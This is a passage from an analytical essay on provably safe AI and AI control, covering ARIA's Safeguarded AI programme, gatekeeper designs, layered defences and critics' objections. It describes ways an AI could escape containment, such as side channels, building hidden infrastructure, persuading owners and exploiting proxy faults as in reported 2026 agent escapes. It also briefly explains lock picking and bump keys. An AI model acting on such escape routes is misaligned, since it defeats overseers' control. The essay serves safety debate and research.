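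An assurance case makes such an assumption visible, so that investigators and regulators can question it. They can also reasonably estimate from flight records how often pilots disobey by accident. The records are much less useful for the last row of the table, because past flights are a poor guide to how often someone will broadcast false signals.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on the tools that such guarantees would need, through a programme with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple launched the programme and now advises it, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks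 its proposals.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that sets an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose a power grid has a 2 per cent chance of a winter blackout without the AI. A specification of this kind might require the AI to raise that chance by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The comparison avoids blaming the AI for blackouts that storms would have caused anyway, but both probabilities come from the world model, so the chance that the model is wrong remains a separate risk.

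Ammann accepts that this risk remains after a proof. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, she writes, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme's goals therefore include tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model of the environment. She also notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system in question. Critics had similarly argued that buyers of DNA synthesisers could not confirm that a machine matched its proof without intensive and continuous physical inspection.

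The programme has changed direction because AI improved faster than its leaders expected. It moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected no team for the fine-tuning work, since he expected AI to gain many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

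ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, although the first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027. Cybersecurity is a sensible first target because programs can be described much more exactly than power grids or people. But this choice also means we will probably learn more from the programme's early results about how cheaply AI can produce proofs than about how often models of the physical world are wrong.

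### Layers of defence

If no single proof removes the risk, engineers can combine a proof with other protections. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI safety, defends this approach in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025). He compares each protection to a slice of Swiss cheese and hopes the holes in a stack of slices will not line up. In his terms, a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world.

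Dougherty thinks proofs are most useful for hardening infrastructure and for restricting what an AI can do. In one design, the AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification chosen by its overseers. He concedes that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could probably escape through side channels. He is betting that AI systems will become very good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous, which would leave time to use the proofs. In conversation with Dougherty, Omohundro said he would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace layered defence.

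How much a stack of layers helps depends on whether they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation, in which two independent layers that each fail once in *n* cases both fail only once in *n*² cases. With *n* = 100, that is once in 10,000. But if the same 1 per cent of attacks defeats both layers, the combined failure rate is still 1 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but warn that it is difficult to show how much diversity helps in a particular case.

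An adversary makes it harder to justify treating two layers as independent, because someone who knows both can look for an attack that defeats both. Engineers can respond by choosing layers that rely on different assumptions. For example, a second proof about the same circuit model adds almost nothing against an attack that exploits power consumption, but replacing the secret key daily can still help because it does not rely on that model.

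## Where critics and proponents part

Omohundro accepts that engineers must combine proven and unproven components for some time, but he regards every unproven part as a potential vulnerability. Many of his critics also want wider use of formal verification. They disagree with him about how much we can conclude about harm in the world from a proof about a device, and about whether better AI can supply what the proof leaves out.

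### Secure infrastructure or safe outcomes

Critics read Tegmark and Omohundro as promising that proofs would prevent harm itself, and the paper's wording supports that reading. Tegmark and Omohundro write that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a survey of catastrophic AI risks, including bioterrorism and automated warfare. They add that anyone who wants an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

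Omohundro later described a narrower aim. He wants infrastructure that AI systems cannot exploit: software without security holes, encryption that withstands mathematical attacks, hardware that doesn't leak signals, and social institutions that resist manipulation. He thinks critics are attacking "magical" proposals he is not making, such as working out which DNA sequences are safe or finding bad thoughts inside a huge neural network.

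DNA synthesisers show the difference. Anyone can buy one for a few thousand dollars, and many will make whatever sequence the owner enters. Omohundro proposes a machine that requires a digital signature from an authority, such as a committee that oversees research. If *s* is the sequence, σ the signature and *k* the authority's public key, the guarantee is

the machine makes *s* only if σ is a valid signature on *s* under *k*.

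Engineers can state this without any biology. The critics had a different guarantee in mind:

the machine makes *s* only if *s* is harmless to people.

They argued that proving this would mean simulating a virus in a human body for years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a verifier could use a cautious bound instead of a full simulation. But a bound that ignored most of the biology would also reject most useful sequences. Requiring the committee's signature avoids the problem by leaving the biological judgement to people. If the committee signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it without violating the theorem.

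Another objection came from the participant who described harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server. The participant strongly favours programs that carry proofs, and pointed out that such a proof can show that a program never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But whether the program harms other software also depends on that software. For any message a program can send, somebody could have written a server that crashes on receiving it, so no proof about the program alone can show that it is harmless to every server, unless it sends nothing.

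One reply, suggested by Omohundro's narrower aim, is that if a server's owner proves that the server withstands every possible message, nobody has to prove anything about the sender. But this protects only owners who have replaced their systems, and Omohundro expects the transition to be dangerous. Another participant noted that an AI could avoid protected infrastructure by building its own somewhere hidden, perhaps underground. Omohundro called this a potentially huge problem and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to operate within a single proven infrastructure.

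An AI can cause some kinds of harm without exploiting a security hole. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* imagined an AI using a convincing but mistaken argument to persuade an owner inside an impregnable fortress to give up their own goals. No one has breached the fortress, but it isn't clear that the owner's property is secure. Settling that would require a definition of what it means to subvert a person, and the commenter doubted that philosophers would produce one in time.

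The same commenter asked how a programme that began with verified voting rules and prediction markets could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the modest aims were only for the initial stage. He thought it might later be possible to put absolute limits on the world's total computing power and on uncontrolled self-improvement. The critics therefore misread his immediate plans but not his long-term hopes, which would require modelling much more than a lock or a synthesiser.

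Omohundro also says that people have the logic of his proposal backwards. He claims that if a system really has a safety property, a formal proof of it exists, not that formal methods can guarantee any property someone might want. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem, but that theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms, and a property can hold for one system without being true in all of them. For example, if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in them will never find one, but this cannot be proved from the axioms. Engineers can usually avoid such cases by designing systems that are easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends, but they still need axioms that are true of the machine.

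### Bridges built by an enemy

Omohundro uses long-lived bridges to show that engineering models can be reliable. He wants engineers to write their design rules in Lean, so that "this design follows the rules" becomes a theorem. An AI could then design a bridge and supply the proof, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or hiring an expert.

A participant replied that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still build one that did. Let K(d) mean that design *d* follows the rules, and S(d) that it is safe. The Lean certificate proves K(d) for one design, but protection against a hostile designer requires a much stronger theorem:

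for every design *d*, if K(d) then S(d).

Suppose one in a million designs that follow the rules is unsafe. Honest engineers would almost never choose an unsafe one by accident, so centuries of standing bridges would not reveal the flaw in the rules. But a hostile AI could search for one.

Honest engineers have sometimes found such a flaw themselves. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of a much stronger wind, but not for how wind can twist a flexible deck.

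Omohundro said he had not offered bridges as evidence about hostile designers and agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants a proof that covers every action a specified class of these adversaries could take. One way to construct it is branch and bound, in which a verifier divides the possible actions into regions and calculates a limit on the damage in each. It sets aside the safe regions and divides the others further.

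The division matters because simple calculations can give very loose limits. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but basic interval arithmetic treats the two copies of *x* as if they could differ, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval into ten parts narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1 for each part. But the number of regions to check can grow quickly. If an attack depends on 20 quantities and the verifier divides each into ten parts, there are 10²⁰ regions. A good method can discard most of them in large groups, but it isn't guaranteed to.

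Branch and bound could prove the stronger theorem about bridges, but only for the kinds of failure the model includes. If the model included only steady wind, a verifier could search every region and still approve the Tacoma Narrows design. The two sides largely agree that existing rules are not enough. They disagree about whether engineers can write down the possible failures completely enough for a proof to help, which resembles the earlier objection about choosing a level of detail.

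### Whether the machine is the one in the proof

Even if an engineer proves that a synthesiser design makes only signed sequences, a buyer still has to know that their machine has that design. Critics point out that its circuits could contain a manufacturing defect or a deliberate backdoor, and that finding one might require having the full design and taking the machine apart down to its smallest components. Someone could also alter the machine after an inspection, so inspectors would have to keep returning, and their access would create a new security risk. People who use an AI system over the internet cannot inspect it at all. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, had hoped that certificates would let people cooperate with minimal trust.

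Tegmark and Omohundro's key-erasing hardware is a partial answer. In a typical arrangement, a customer sends the device an unpredictable number, and the device signs it together with a summary of the software it is running. Once the device erases its key, it can no longer produce a valid signature. The customer can check the signature from anywhere, so the method also works for internet services.

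A valid signature shows that somebody still has the key. To conclude that the device is intact, the customer has to assume that nobody can copy the key without setting off the sensors. Timing and power attacks are a reason to doubt this, because the attacker may be able to get the key without touching the casing. Tamper sensors also cannot detect a backdoor that the factory built in before it installed the key.

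Omohundro proposes to cover the device's earlier history with records. After the *Dali* struck the bridge in Baltimore, he asked about the history of the ship's generators and why no emergency anchor had dropped. He wants trustworthy data about where each component came from and how it was made and maintained. Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but not that the record was true, since a worker who installs a worn bearing can sign a record saying that it is new.

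Omohundro agrees that today's rules on testing and record-keeping are open to corruption. He expects robots to do much of the physical work in future, and each physical system to have a "digital twin", a detailed, up-to-date computer model. This would give dishonest workers fewer opportunities, but people would then need evidence that the robots' sensors and controllers were working properly.

A participant in the discussion described how much has to go right for a ship not to hit a bridge. Engineers have to design the ship safely, managers must not remove safety features to save money, and the shipyard must follow the design. The crew has to operate and maintain the ship properly, and nothing unplanned for can happen. All this has to hold for about 60,000 ships. The participant thought a proof would help mainly with the design, and suspected that most failures came from the later steps.

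Tamper sensing could still make inspection much cheaper. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of new machines, and sensors could protect the rest after they left the factory. Sampling is better at catching widespread faults than a single targeted attack. If one machine in 100 had a backdoor, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But an attacker who needed only one altered machine among a million would almost certainly escape detection.

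### What cheaper proofs would change

Critics predicted in 2024 that AI would not remove the main obstacles until it was superintelligent, if at all. They expected it to help with proofs but thought modelling and specification were harder. They doubted that adding AI systems at the level of human experts would transform physics, biology or brain scanning, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on those fields. Tegmark and Omohundro had acknowledged a similar problem. Turning an AI's opaque knowledge into readable code might require an AI with roughly human abilities, and some researchers think that would be too late.

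AI has made rapid progress on proofs. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. In a talk published in November 2025, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. He also gave results for "vericoding", in which an AI generates formally verified code. The AI succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in Rust (a common language for systems software) and 27 per cent in Lean.

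*GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by the researcher Theodore Ehrenborg on testing AI systems at this work. According to the announcement, the most impressive AI proofs had been of mathematical theorems, and the same techniques could not be applied directly to proving that software meets its specification. The critics were therefore right to separate proving from the rest of the work, although the gap between mathematics and software may close much faster than the one between software and biology.

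*Who Watches the Watchers* describes two faults in lean-zip, a file-compression library with proofs in Lean. One was in the code that reads an archive's header, which had no proofs. It read a size from an untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking the number. The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run. Proofs that took less work would help with the first fault, because developers could then verify the rest of the library. The second fault was in code that the proofs assumed was correct. Developers could verify the runtime too, but they would still be relying on the compiler that builds it and the processor that runs it.

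Verification worked where people had applied it. The same article mentions a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. The researchers found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps, but they found some in the unverified part that first reads the program.

It is much less clear that faster proving leads to better world models. In one hardware project from 2023, a computer took 7.5 hours to prove that a circuit divides numbers correctly. A better prover might take a second, but it would prove the same theorem about ones and zeros, which includes no information about voltage or temperature.

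Omohundro argues that formalising an argument is not much extra work once somebody understands it. Formal proofs are typically about four to ten times as long as informal ones, so a programmer who knows why a program is correct should be able to have an AI write the proof. This is a good argument for software, but nobody begins with an informal proof that a new drug is safe for every patient. Chemists and doctors rely on trials because they do not know enough to deduce whether a drug is safe.

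AI could also translate textbooks and engineering manuals into formal statements, which is called autoformalisation. This would make existing knowledge far easier to use in proofs, but a proof checker cannot verify that a translation is faithful. Suppose a manual says that a beam is safe "under normal loads", and the AI translates this into a list of ten loads. The checker will accept a correct proof about those ten, even if the manual's writers had an eleventh in mind. A commenter on Tegmark and Omohundro's paper worried that the formal version of a simple safety rule might become as hard to read as the neural network it was meant to control.

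Measurement is a further obstacle. In 2024 scientists at Google and their colleagues finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, which contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The data filled 1.4 petabytes. The sample was roughly a millionth of a brain, so a complete map at the same detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes. A faster theorem prover would not collect any of this data. The difficulty applies mainly to guarantees about what happens to people, since a synthesiser that checks signatures needs no such map.

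Making proofs easier to produce could still improve world models indirectly. Engineers could prove that a circuit model covers every behavior a more detailed transistor model allows, or derive many more predictions from a model and test them in the laboratory. They could also redesign hardware so that a simpler model is enough, as seL4's developers did by resetting the processor core. All of this would reveal errors sooner, but someone would still have to measure the machine.

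Even perfect software may leave most of the risk. According to an analysis that critics cite, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming faults account for roughly a fifth of the risk. Removing those faults would cut the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Software faults may be the more urgent problem for containing AI agents. The reported incidents of 2026 in which agents left their test environments resulted from ordinary software and configuration faults, such as the flawed proxy in the Hugging Face case, rather than physical effects. Easier verification could prevent some such failures without a model of transistors.

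### Hatfield-Dodds on the limits of verification

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs by generating random inputs and checking whether stated properties hold. About a million developers use it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

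One of his arguments is that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he thinks this makes their conclusions irrelevant to the real system. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* similarly predicted that tracking every possible rounding error through Llama 3 405B, a large language model, would give bounds too loose to rule out anything of interest.

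Omohundro replied that the large model can write a small program or control policy for the task, with a proof that the program is safe, so nobody needs to put bounds on the model itself. He added that if the model can't do this, it should not act in a dangerous setting. The commenter thought this would make AI systems hopelessly uncompetitive. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. A company might therefore accept such a rule for a DNA synthesiser but not for most of its other work.

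Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that guaranteed-safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing what might go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. But threat modelling also depends on beliefs about the world, so it moves the problem too. Threat modelling takes less work and is easier to revise, while a formal model lets people check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

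As an exercise, he asks what a safety specification for a biology laboratory would look like. It would have to prevent dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research, such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work. This is a problem with the specification as well as the world model, and better physics would not solve it. In the talk he says proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". That is a fair objection to the strong guarantee, but it does not affect the signature check.

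He also warns against assuming that AI will remain a tool. Someone can ask a tool which action to take next, send the answer to a robot, and repeat. This turns the tool into an agent with almost no extra programming. Omohundro's design offers some protection because its robots would require a proof before acting, but other robots would still act without one.

### The unpickable lock and the bet

Hatfield-Dodds thought the provably unpickable lock that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed would be a good test of the whole approach. A lock has few parts, and its designers need no model of human biology or society, but a manufactured lock never matches its design exactly.

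In a common door lock, the key lifts a row of spring-loaded pins to the right heights, which frees a cylinder to turn. Because the metal is slightly irregular, gently turning the cylinder without the key usually jams one pin before the others. A picker can feel for that pin, lift it into place, and move on to the next. With six pins and ten possible heights for each, there are a million possible keys, but a picker who can find each height separately, just as the password check allowed each letter to be found separately, needs to try at most 60 positions.

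Omohundro's suggestion to separate the part that senses the key from the part that checks it would remove this leak, but an attacker might still use force. Someone can insert a "bump key", which has all its cuts filed down, and tap it with a mallet. This makes the pins jump and can open the lock in seconds without revealing the pins' heights. A proof would therefore have to cover what an attacker can move as well as what the attacker can learn, for every lock within the factory's tolerances.

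Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would attempt such a lock or that any attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he meant that the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. If the bet produces a winner, Goldhaber gains on average as long as his chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

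They agreed these terms:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, nobody has formally verified a design against mechanical picking, or nobody has made three consistent locks | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| Someone picks the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| By the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed | Goldhaber wins |
| It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no expert makes a credible attempt | Each gives half his stake to charity |

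The lock's design must be available to the people trying to pick it and allow at least a thousand different keys. The team that runs LessWrong, the forum where the bet was made, will settle disputes.

By April 2025 Goldhaber had lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the bet to under 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start in the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. As of 21 July 2026, there was no mention in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* of an attempt at the lock or a settlement of the bet.

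If nobody builds the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will win, but the result would mainly show that nobody gave the project enough time or money, and would provide no evidence about whether the lock was possible. Goldhaber has argued that it is unfair to call guaranteed-safe AI vaporware based on its first year, because several researchers had planned to clarify the concepts first and build later with better AI tools. But the lock was meant to be a small, concrete project, so its absence by the end of 2026 would count against optimistic timetables.

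It would be more informative if somebody built a verified lock and an expert picked it. Investigators could then find out whether the model had omitted a physical effect, the factory had departed from the design, or the proof had defined picking too narrowly. The definition could matter a great deal, because the bet's stated terms do not settle whether trying every key counts as picking. A machine that tried one key every ten seconds would get through a thousand keys in under three hours and a million in nearly four months.

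If the experts failed to pick the lock, that would be good evidence that engineers can model a small device well enough to make it resist skilled people with mechanical tools. But the evidence would come from a limited number of attempts, and a better lock picker might succeed later. The proof also would not cover someone who drilled through the door or persuaded the owner to open it.
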